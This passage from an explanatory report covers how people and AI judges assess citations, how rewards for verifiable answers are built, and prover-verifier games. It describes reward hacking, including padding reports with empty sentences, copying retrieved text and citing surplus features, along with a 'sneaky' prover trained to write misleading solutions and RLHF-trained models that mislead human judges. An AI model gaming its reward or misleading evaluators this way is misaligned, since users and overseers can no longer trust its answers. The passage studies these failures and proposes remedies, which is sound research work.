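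Such warnings can also make readers too suspicious. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance on the AI system but led people to reject more of its correct answers.

### Whether readers use the evidence

Warren and colleagues also ran three studies on factuality indicators, features such as source links and confidence labels that help people judge an answer. In interviews, eight young Americans who regularly used AI said they wanted sources, but several admitted they might not take the time to open them. One said that in a rush she would probably not want the "extra work". The participants preferred excerpts that showed exactly which text supported a claim, and menus that opened within the answer instead of pop-ups.

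The complaint about effort comes from those eight interviews. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, people were neutral on whether fact-checking takes too much time, with an average of 2.92 out of 5.

In the third study, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a right or wrong answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons or confidence labels. Readers rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63 out of 5). Among those who saw a confidence label, high confidence raised the rating by 0.15 over low confidence, about as much as being right did. The differences between types of indicator were small and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Nobody could open a source in a screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether easier access to sources would have helped.

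In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) gave people access to the evidence while they judged factual claims with AI advice. They consistently used it, but less often when they also had a written explanation. A builder who wants readers to look at the source may therefore do better to put the excerpt before any explanation.

Looking at evidence doesn't necessarily change what people do with an answer. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used an interface that compared the claims in an AI answer with claims and evidence from the source papers. They trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but edited them in much the same way. The system was slow and complicated and the participants were short of time, so a faster version might have had more effect.

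### Proofs checked by computer

In mathematics, checking a proof can take almost no human effort. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then tests whether every step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A reader who trusts the program doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is.

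In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

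Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula that looks familiar may mean something else. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Checking the statement and its definitions takes expertise, but it is usually much less work than checking the proof. Most everyday questions, such as how much heat a ton of coal coke gives off, can't be checked this way because a proof can't establish the answer.

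## Measuring whether people and AI judges reward the appearance of support

Preference tuning trains a model towards whichever of two answers a person or an AI judge preferred, so the model learns to produce whatever those raters reward. A link to a page on the right subject is much easier to produce than a link to a page that supports the sentence. If raters reward both equally, nothing in the training pushes the model towards links that support the sentence. Developers can check the votes for this before they train anything, which takes less work than discovering it in the finished model. Training with a preference model built on surface features is covered in a later section.

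### Votes from the public

Researchers usually analyse such votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and predicts from the difference in strengths how likely one answer is to beat another. To study citations, they add the difference in the number of citations, or in any other feature, and the fitted coefficient shows how strongly that difference goes with winning:

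chance that the first answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength difference + coefficient × feature difference))

The feature differences are normalized. If two models are equally strong and a feature's coefficient is 0.29, a one-unit lead in that feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%. The coefficient measures only an association, so a feature that tends to accompany better answers will get a positive coefficient even if no voter notices it.

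*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks from visitors to a public website. Visitors asked their own questions, saw answers with clickable citations from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and voted for one. Answers with more citations won more often (0.209), and so did longer answers (0.334).

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether support mattered to voters by downloading the pages cited in about 780 conversations. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers into claims and labelled each page as supporting its claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficient relating citations to votes was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters evidently gave a system about as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

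Answers also did slightly better when they cited technology sites, blogs or social media, and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia. Some of this may be sensible, since an encyclopedia article is a poor source for recent news such as the result of yesterday's match.

### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. In it, 102 researchers cast 20,832 votes. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and had received an hour of training. For the citation analysis, another AI judge, o4-mini, labelled the citations in a random sample of 3,000 votes.

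| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (irrelevant and contradicting together) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted in the row above |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Length of answer | +0.334 | +0.141 |

Citations that supported an answer made the researchers more likely to vote for it, and citations that did not made them less likely to, by about the same amount. The total number of citations barely mattered, which makes sense if these two effects offset each other.

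Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed SciArena's votes in August 2026. They kept the 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had citations and the voter had a clear preference. Their statistical model separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, and controlled for length and for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. It also let the effects differ between subjects, question types and pairs of AI models. They measured variety as

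diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, and four citations to one paper give 0.

An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The citation estimate is fairly secure, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to −1.8, but the interval for diversity only just excludes zero.

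Voters seem to have disliked seeing the same papers cited repeatedly, and I think this result mostly reflects that rather than a preference for answers with few references. Citing four papers once each and citing the same four papers twice each both give a diversity of 2, although the second answer has twice as many citations. When diversity is held fixed, extra citations are therefore largely repeats. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the penalty for bad citations.

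The same pattern appeared in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons judged by annotators at PhD level. Diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and citation count lowered it by 6.5. These annotators also penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list, where a numbered citation had no entry or an entry was never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points.

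### Why the public and the researchers differed

Expertise is the obvious explanation. SciArena's voters judged work in fields they knew, and its citations give an author and year, so a researcher may recognize a paper and know roughly what it found without opening it. A Search Arena user who sees a link to an unfamiliar website has to open it to find out what it says.

Access to the sources alone can't explain much, because both groups could look at them. Checking the sources probably took more effort for one group than for the other. People rarely open sources, so a group that can judge a citation from its label has a large advantage.

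The tasks differed too. In SciArena, both AI models received the same 30 retrieved passages, and software converted their answers to plain text with uniform citations. In Search Arena, each system ran its own search. A system that searched more thoroughly would tend to write a better answer and also cite more pages, some of them irrelevant. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9% of its contests when it used more search material and 57.6% when it used less. Voters may have preferred answers with irrelevant citations because those answers were better in other ways. Only about a fifth of Search Arena's questions were simple requests for a fact, and someone who wants a laptop recommendation may care less whether each sentence has support.

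Long answers contain more claims and therefore more citations of every kind, and the public liked long answers. Miroyan and colleagues describe no control for length when they compare supporting and irrelevant citations, so length may have inflated both coefficients. Length could also have raised SciArena's coefficient for bad citations, but that coefficient was still negative. The evidence that researchers penalize bad citations is therefore stronger than the evidence that the public is indifferent to them. Controls can also reverse an effect. The original SciArena analysis found a small positive effect of citation count, which became negative in Hou and colleagues' reanalysis.

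An AI judge labelled the citations, which adds another doubt. The Search Arena judge could label a page as supporting, contradicting or "completely irrelevant", so no label clearly fit a page that was on the right subject but lacked the fact. If the judge also mislabelled some supporting citations as irrelevant, the two coefficients would be closer together than they should be. On inspection, some "irrelevant" citations accompanied claims that differed only subtly from the page, and a voter would have had to read the page closely to notice the difference.

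Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. I suspect that expertise and the shared passages account for most of the difference, but a study that showed SciArena's answers to the general public would test this far better than further analysis of the existing votes.

### AI judges that cannot see the sources

Votes from researchers are expensive, so developers often use AI judges instead. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same SciArena pairs. Skywork-Critic was specially trained as a judge, and the other three were general-purpose models. All four were prompted to consider "appropriate use of citations", but they received only the question and the two answers, while the human voters also had access to the cited papers.

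The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation. "n.s." marks effects that Hou and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

| Judge | More varied sources | More citations | Longer answer | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
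| Gemma3-27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

All four judges rewarded a varied reference list about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. Three also favoured longer answers, but the researchers did not. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their decisions. Skywork-Critic, which was specially trained, had no length bias but penalized extra citations far more heavily than people did.

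On ResearchQA, the AI judges did not reliably penalize mismatches between the text and the reference list, although they could have found these without opening any source. Hou and colleagues then added errors to the reference list of one answer in each pair, leaving its text unchanged. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping links between references, so that each title had the wrong one, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges.

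That last result is the most worrying for readers, because a reader who clicks a swapped link lands on the wrong page. The judges reacted more to a garbled title than to a swapped link, although a reader would see the garbled title at once. They also penalized wrong past years more than future years, although a future year is impossible and a wrong past year is hard to detect without looking it up. Their reactions did not reflect a careful check of the references.

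A model trained on such votes would be rewarded for writing long answers with tidy and varied reference lists, whether or not the papers supported its claims. None of the four judges is a leading model today. Stronger models may recall more papers from training, but they still can't read a page they haven't been given. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, the best of 14 AI judges, OpenAI's o3, picked the same answer as the human voter 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like the other four judges, o3 was given only the question and the answers. When a second researcher from a similar field judged the same pairs, agreement was 82%.

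### Experiments on trust

Votes can show only that citations and preferences are correlated. Two experiments assigned citations at random, so they can test whether citations have a causal effect, but both measured trust rather than preference between answers.

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online. Each asked ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. Some of those with citations saw the top search results for the answer, while the others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

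Valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by about 0.13 points, 0.268 less than valid ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Ding and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that citations increase trust even when they are random. The group sizes imply a standard error of roughly 0.1 for the gain of 0.13, so the true gain could easily be zero. The real uncertainty is larger, because their published code treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. The penalty for random links is better supported, though the same flaw affects it. People apparently noticed some of the mismatches, perhaps because a random link can be obviously unrelated to the question.

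Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. But the experiment can't show that checking lowers trust, because participants chose when to check and, as Ding and colleagues had predicted, people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. Participants' trust ratings for later answers did not fall significantly after they found a random link.

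The second experiment, in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), was much larger, with 4,927 American adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine set questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, with the same wording for everyone. They rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the average was the trust score, from 1 to 7.

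The 785 people who saw references gave trust scores 0.091 points higher than the 814 who saw the same AI answers without them. This effect is small, about 1.5% of the scale's range. Valid citations had a larger effect on trust in Ding and colleagues' experiment, about 4% of the range, perhaps because those participants had asked their own questions. Marking statements as uncertain or well supported lowered trust by 0.157 points, a larger change than references produced.

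Li and Aral also tested whether bad references reduce trust. Each person in the reference group saw some answers with the original links and some with one link replaced by a bad one. Trust was 0.021 points lower for the altered answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when "hallucinated, invalid or broken".

The test was milder than that conclusion suggests. Each altered answer had only one bad link, and the remaining references still justified some trust. In five of the seven questions, the bad link was broken, which nobody could notice without clicking. In the other two, it led to an irrelevant page, and the estimate for those questions is too imprecise to be useful. The experiment shows that one bad link among several good ones reduces trust in an answer little, if at all, but it didn't test what happens when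 every link is bad. Ding and colleagues tested something closer to that, and people did react.

References made people spend about six seconds longer on each question, but a bad link did not measurably change the time they spent or their trust. The two experiments show that citations can make people more trusting, but because neither varied whether the answers were true, they don't show how often this leads people to believe something false.

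### Which raters can tell the difference

In these studies, only researchers judging answers in their own fields clearly distinguished supporting citations from other citations in their votes. Even for them, when two models were equally strong, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raised the chance of winning only from 50% to about 54%. Votes also reflect an answer's content, length and style, so votes alone, even from experts, are a weak signal for training a model to cite well.

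A better protocol is to have raters judge usefulness first, with the citations hidden, and then judge support separately, as Liu and colleagues did. Citations then can't inflate the usefulness rating, and raters are less likely to excuse a bad citation because the answer is fluent. Miroyan and colleagues similarly turned off their search system's inline citations when they entered it in a general chatbot contest, to avoid biasing the votes.

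Ordinary people can probably judge support if they can see the passage. The CSIRO participants caught most of the wrong answers when they were shown three retrieved paragraphs. AI judges can also judge support if they receive the source text. The judges in earlier sections made many mistakes even with the sources, but they were assessing whether the sources supported the answers. Hou and colleagues recommend giving AI judges access to the cited documents and giving both human and AI judges clearer instructions about citations.

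A developer can also test its own raters before training on their votes. In a random share of the answer pairs, it can replace one answer's links with links from unrelated questions, then compare how often the altered answers win with how often similar answers win in untouched pairs. If the raters notice bad citations, the altered answers should win less often. Detecting a drop of 10 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 400 votes on altered pairs and 400 on untouched ones. Detecting a five-point drop takes about four times as many.

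This test is easier when the replacement links come from unrelated questions. A harder version uses pages that are on the right subject but lack the fact in question, which was the most common failure in the audit of commercial research agents. If raters catch only the unrelated links, a model trained on their ratings would still learn that citing a page on the right subject is good enough.

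## Training a model to give verifiable answers

Developers can reward a model for the things that make an answer checkable, instead of training it on overall votes. If an answer cites sources, the reward can depend on whether each source supports its claim. If a solution shows its working, the reward can depend on whether a weaker model can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Rewarding right answers alone is evidently not enough, since it did not noticeably improve the citations of the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested.

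### Rewarding citations

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open deep research agent with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example research sessions, most of which GPT-5 had written. Then they used reinforcement learning. The agent writes eight reports on each question, an AI judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring reports more likely. The main part of the score comes from a rubric, a list of things that a good report on that question should contain. A separate reward covers the citations:

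citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid citations

A citation is valid if it points to an extract that the agent retrieved. Software can check this by looking up the extract's identifier, which discourages invented sources. An answer with no citations gets 0 for this part.

To score a cited claim, the judge first decides whether the cited extracts support it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), then whether they are relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The claim score is the harmonic mean of these two scores. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one.

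| Claim | Support | Relevance | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its source fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its source partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Its source is relevant but does not support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Its source is irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It has no citation but needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It has no citation and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most common failure in the audit of commercial research agents was citing a relevant page that doesn't support the claim, and here such a claim scores 0. Including the relevance verdict has little effect on scores, mainly raising the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67. A source that supports a claim is nearly always relevant to it, and a claim without support scores 0 either way.

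### DeepRubric's version

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, kept the claim scores and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but changed the part for valid citations. They multiply the share of valid citations by the share of cited claims that are long enough to mean something (at least four words or similar units, and 18 characters). A model therefore can't gain much by attaching citations to fragments. They also multiply by

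0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × (different valid citations / 6, up to a maximum of 1)

where spread measures how well the citations are distributed through the report. If an answer has two different valid citations, adding four more raises the citation reward by about 0.05, whatever the extra sources contain.

The instructions for DeepRubric's judge are also lenient. A claim counts as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it, so a sentence with one wrong figure could get full marks. Overlooking details was already the main weakness of the AI judge whose errors Li and colleagues examined in AttributionBench.

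In DeepRubric, the citation reward makes up 20% of the total reward. The rubric makes up 50%, the output format 20% and the number of searches 10%.

### What the training gained

Both groups tested their agents on a set of questions about scientific literature, with an AI judge scoring the citations.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, no further training | 53.7% | 40.3% |
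| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepRubric after fine-tuning | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4% | 81.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's precision by 25 points and its recall by 20. DeepRubric gained less, 8 and 11 points, because it started from a higher level. The comparison with OpenAI's product, which has since changed, is not quite fair because DR Tulu cites short extracts while OpenAI's agent gives links, so the researchers had to download the pages and use their text as evidence. Ai2 ScholarQA had the best citations without this training. It runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed sequence of steps, so a well-designed pipeline around a stronger model can do at least as well.

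The gains come from the whole reinforcement learning stage, and it is hard to say how much the citation reward contributed. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two at step 650 and continued both to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The run without it averaged slightly higher across four benchmarks (61.2 against 60.6). They conclude that the rubrics drive the gains.

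But both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, by which time the reward had stopped improving. The test therefore shows only that the reward was unnecessary for the next 650 steps. In the main run, the researchers switched it off at step 650, partly because the extra calls to the judge greatly slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped, which suggests that a model can lose some of its citation habits when they aren't rewarded.

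### Raising the reward without better evidence

Suppose a report makes four claims and all its citations are valid. Two claims have full support and score 1, and the other two have none and score 0. The citation reward is

0.6 × 2/4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70

Now add four commonplaces that need no citation, such as "This question has several aspects." Each scores 1, so six of the eight claims now score 1:

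0.6 × 6/8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85

The evidence is the same, but the reader has more text to get through. With 36 such sentences instead of four, the reward would be 0.97. Deleting the two unsupported claims would raise it to 1, even if those claims are true.

In DeepRubric, an increase of 0.15 in the citation reward adds 0.03 to the total, assuming the part for valid citations stays the same. Its rubrics have seven criteria on average, each scored from 0 to 4, so with equal weights, improving the report by one point on one criterion adds only about 0.018. Four empty sentences that raise the citation reward by 0.15 would therefore add more to the total than a one-point improvement in content.

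This comes from analyzing the formula, and neither group reported seeing it. A judge might also decide that some of the added sentences need citations. DeepRubric's judge exempts only introductory phrases, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims that already have citations, but a model can write any number of those.

A simple fix is to average only over claims that have a citation or need one. The four commonplace claims would then have no effect, and the reward would stay at 0.70. A developer could also multiply the two parts of the reward instead of adding them. The published version gives 0.40 to an answer whose citations are all valid, even if none of them supports a claim. Multiplying would give that answer 0 and the earlier example 0.50. Neither change would stop a model from deleting difficult claims, so the rubric still has to reward completeness.

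### Gaming and remedies

Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on the measure used in training but does worse at what that measure stands for. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. Copying this way can leave the question unanswered, as with Bing Chat.

Their remedy is to keep changing the rubric. At each step, another model compares the agent's reports on the same question and writes new criteria, including some that penalise bad habits such as copying. They demonstrated this by training a model on a single request for a survey paper. Some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code. The changing rubric came to penalise the code, and it appeared less often than in a run with a fixed rubric. They do not give a similar measurement for copying.

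They also suspect that the agent can learn to exploit the judge's preferences during training. When they skipped the fine-tuning stage, the agent reached a higher training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks, which used other judges. This may be reward hacking, or the benchmarks may have tested things that the training rubrics did not.

Researchers can rarely tell for certain from real citations whether a model is gaming its reward, because nobody has an exact measure of citation quality. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found that post-trained models invent far more citations when asked for sources. Its answer to whether reward hacking is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not vary any training reward.

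*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoided this problem with an artificial task. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. The researchers could run the program on all 124,416 combinations of feature values, so they knew exactly which features mattered in each case.

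They then trained the model with different rewards and measured the true quality of its explanations, which started at 0.731 out of 1.

| Reward | Score on the training reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true quality | 0.871 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second reward did not penalise surplus features, so the model learned to cite too many. In one explanation it cited eight when three were enough to determine the decision. The model already stated the decision correctly, so the third reward reached its maximum almost at once, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

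The damage from the second reward appeared in all ten repeat runs, though its size varied and in three runs it was within the margin of error. Explaining such decisions is also very different from citing web pages, but the citation rewards in DR Tulu and DeepRubric have the same gap. The judge gives one verdict on all of a claim's sources together, so an irrelevant source doesn't lower the reward if another source supports the claim.

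Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a reward before training with it. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and counted how often each reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. The reward that ignored surplus features did so 21% of the time, while the reward for right decisions did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. A developer could test a citation reward in the same way, by adding empty sentences and unneeded sources to reports and checking whether the score rises.

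Rewarding a model for finding a known source makes it harder for the model to raise its score by padding its answer. *AttriCite* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid a citation in a passage from a scientific paper and had a model search for the missing reference. The reward was 1 if the model chose the paper that the human author had cited and 0 otherwise. Training raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 49.4% to 59.8%. This method works only where somebody has already chosen a source, and it gives 0 for an equally good alternative. It also doesn't check that the cited paper supports the passage.

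### Training against a small checker

Many answers, such as solutions to math problems, have no source to cite. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school math. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became noticeably slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

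The prover-verifier game adds a checker to the training. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each one is to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, measured by the computation used in its initial training. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier trains on solutions that the researchers know to be right or wrong and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round, the solutions all come from the original prover.
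2. The prover trains against this verifier. Its prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover gets a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover gets one for wrong solutions that do.
3. The researchers mix the prover's new solutions into the verifier's training data. Both models then go back to their starting state, and the next round begins with the new data.

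The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above or below the average for that problem. Suppose the prover writes the following four solutions.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
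| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The third row pushes the helpful prover to write clearly, because a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier gets the same reward as a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well, perhaps because the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without judging the mathematics.

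They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. In each round, the prover eventually learned to get high scores with solutions that were mostly wrong. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool, but the solutions didn't clearly become easier for people to judge.

#### Results with people

As the full game went on, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were right. This is encouraging because the training used only the known answers and the small verifier's scores, and no human judged the solutions for it.

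The sneaky prover began making subtler mistakes, such as a single wrong step in turning a word problem into an equation. The contractors caught fewer of these mistakes in later rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training therefore also produces a model that is good at writing misleading solutions. A developer can use those solutions to train checkers, but changing the prompt can switch the same model to the sneaky role.

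Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, possibly because a large verifier can follow working that people can't. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that the smallest and largest verifiers needed different training settings.

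#### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and about 80% for the other model.

At those rates, the legible model makes twice as many mistakes, so readers would have to miss mistakes half as often to end up with the same number of unnoticed errors. If they caught 60% of the less legible model's mistakes, for example, they would need to catch 80% of the legible model's. Even then, they would have more problems without a right answer.

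### Separating the solver from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the accuracy lost by training for legibility might be avoidable. In their game, the prover has to use the same working to find the answer and to explain it to the verifier. Instead, one model could find the answer in whatever way works best, and another could rewrite its working in a readable form.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only to give right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it has to argue for a wrong answer, and it is given the right one so that it can avoid it. The verifier trains on both kinds of translation, as in the original game.

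| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the method lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit, because Kim and Lee's version of that game lost 35 points, compared with about 20 in the original study. They acknowledge that their version may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing the solution.

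The researchers did not test whether people could judge the translations more easily. The translations generally became shorter and better organised, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round. Those are hopeful signs, but a translator could preserve every answer without making any easier to check. The game also ran for only two rounds, with a solver based on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

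The solver's mistakes are the difficult case, because the translator has to present them too. Ideally the translation would make them easy to see, but the published reward does not quite encourage that. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with a below-average verifier score gets −2. One with an above-average score gets a smaller penalty, of at most about 1.73, because the researchers standardise the scores of only four translations at a time. The translator therefore does better by making a wrong answer at least slightly more convincing than average. Training the verifier to reject such translations should counteract this, but confirming that would require a test with readers.

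A translation also doesn't show how the solver reached its answer, so someone investigating a mistake would still need the solver's original working.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What training needs | Tested on | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | Retrieved sources and an AI judge | Long research reports | Whether the source is right and whether the model used it |
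| Matching a known citation | Passages whose authors cited a source | Scientific papers | Whether the source supports the passage |
| Prover-verifier game | Problems with known answers | Grade-school mathematics | Whether it works on other subjects |
| Separate translator | A trained solver and problems with known answers | Grade-school mathematics | Whether people find the translations easier to judge |

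A citation reward is the practical choice for a company whose assistant answers from documents, because nobody needs to know the right answers in advance. However, the model can still earn the full reward by repeating a false statement from a page it retrieved. A prover-verifier game penalises false answers, but training requires an answer key, which rarely exists for open-ended research. The trained verifier doesn't need the key, so a company could also use it to screen new solutions.

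Another advantage of the game is that its verifier keeps training on attempts to fool it, whereas DR Tulu's basic citation formula stays the same even as its rubrics change. A developer could apply the same idea to citation rewards by training a sneaky model to attach relevant pages that don't support its claims, and then training the citation judge to reject those citations. Labelling the examples would be the hard part. Software can compare a mathematical answer with the key, but somebody has to read a page to decide whether it supports a claim, and even careful human judges often disagree.

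## Testing whether that training produces deception

A model rewarded for answers that look well supported may learn to make unsupported answers look well supported too. Several studies have found that models mislead people more after training, but the cause is in dispute, partly because writers use "deception" to mean different things.

### Error, reward hacking and concealment

Suppose a user asks for a source on the heat content of coal coke, and the model cites a report that doesn't exist. This is an error if the model assembled the title from fragments of real ones and had no internal information that the result was false. It is reward hacking if training rewarded answers with references, real or not, and the model learned to supply one. It is concealment if the model has internal information that the report is invented and presents it as real anyway.

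Reward hacking describes how training produced a behavior, whereas error and concealment describe the model's state when it answers. A model could therefore learn to invent references through reward hacking without internally representing any of them as false.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model invents fewer references when it knows more, and changing only the reward makes no difference | A false reference |
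| Reward hacking | Copies of a model that differ only in their training reward invent references at different rates | More invented references after training |
| Concealment | A separate measure of what the model represents contradicts what it tells the user | A convincing false answer |

Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover wrote misleading solutions because training rewarded it for doing so. It is harder to establish whether ordinary training also leads models to write misleading solutions when nobody intends it.

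### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people judge answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to score highly with the reward model.

In the reading task, Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another from general votes on chatbot answers. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

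The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
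| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

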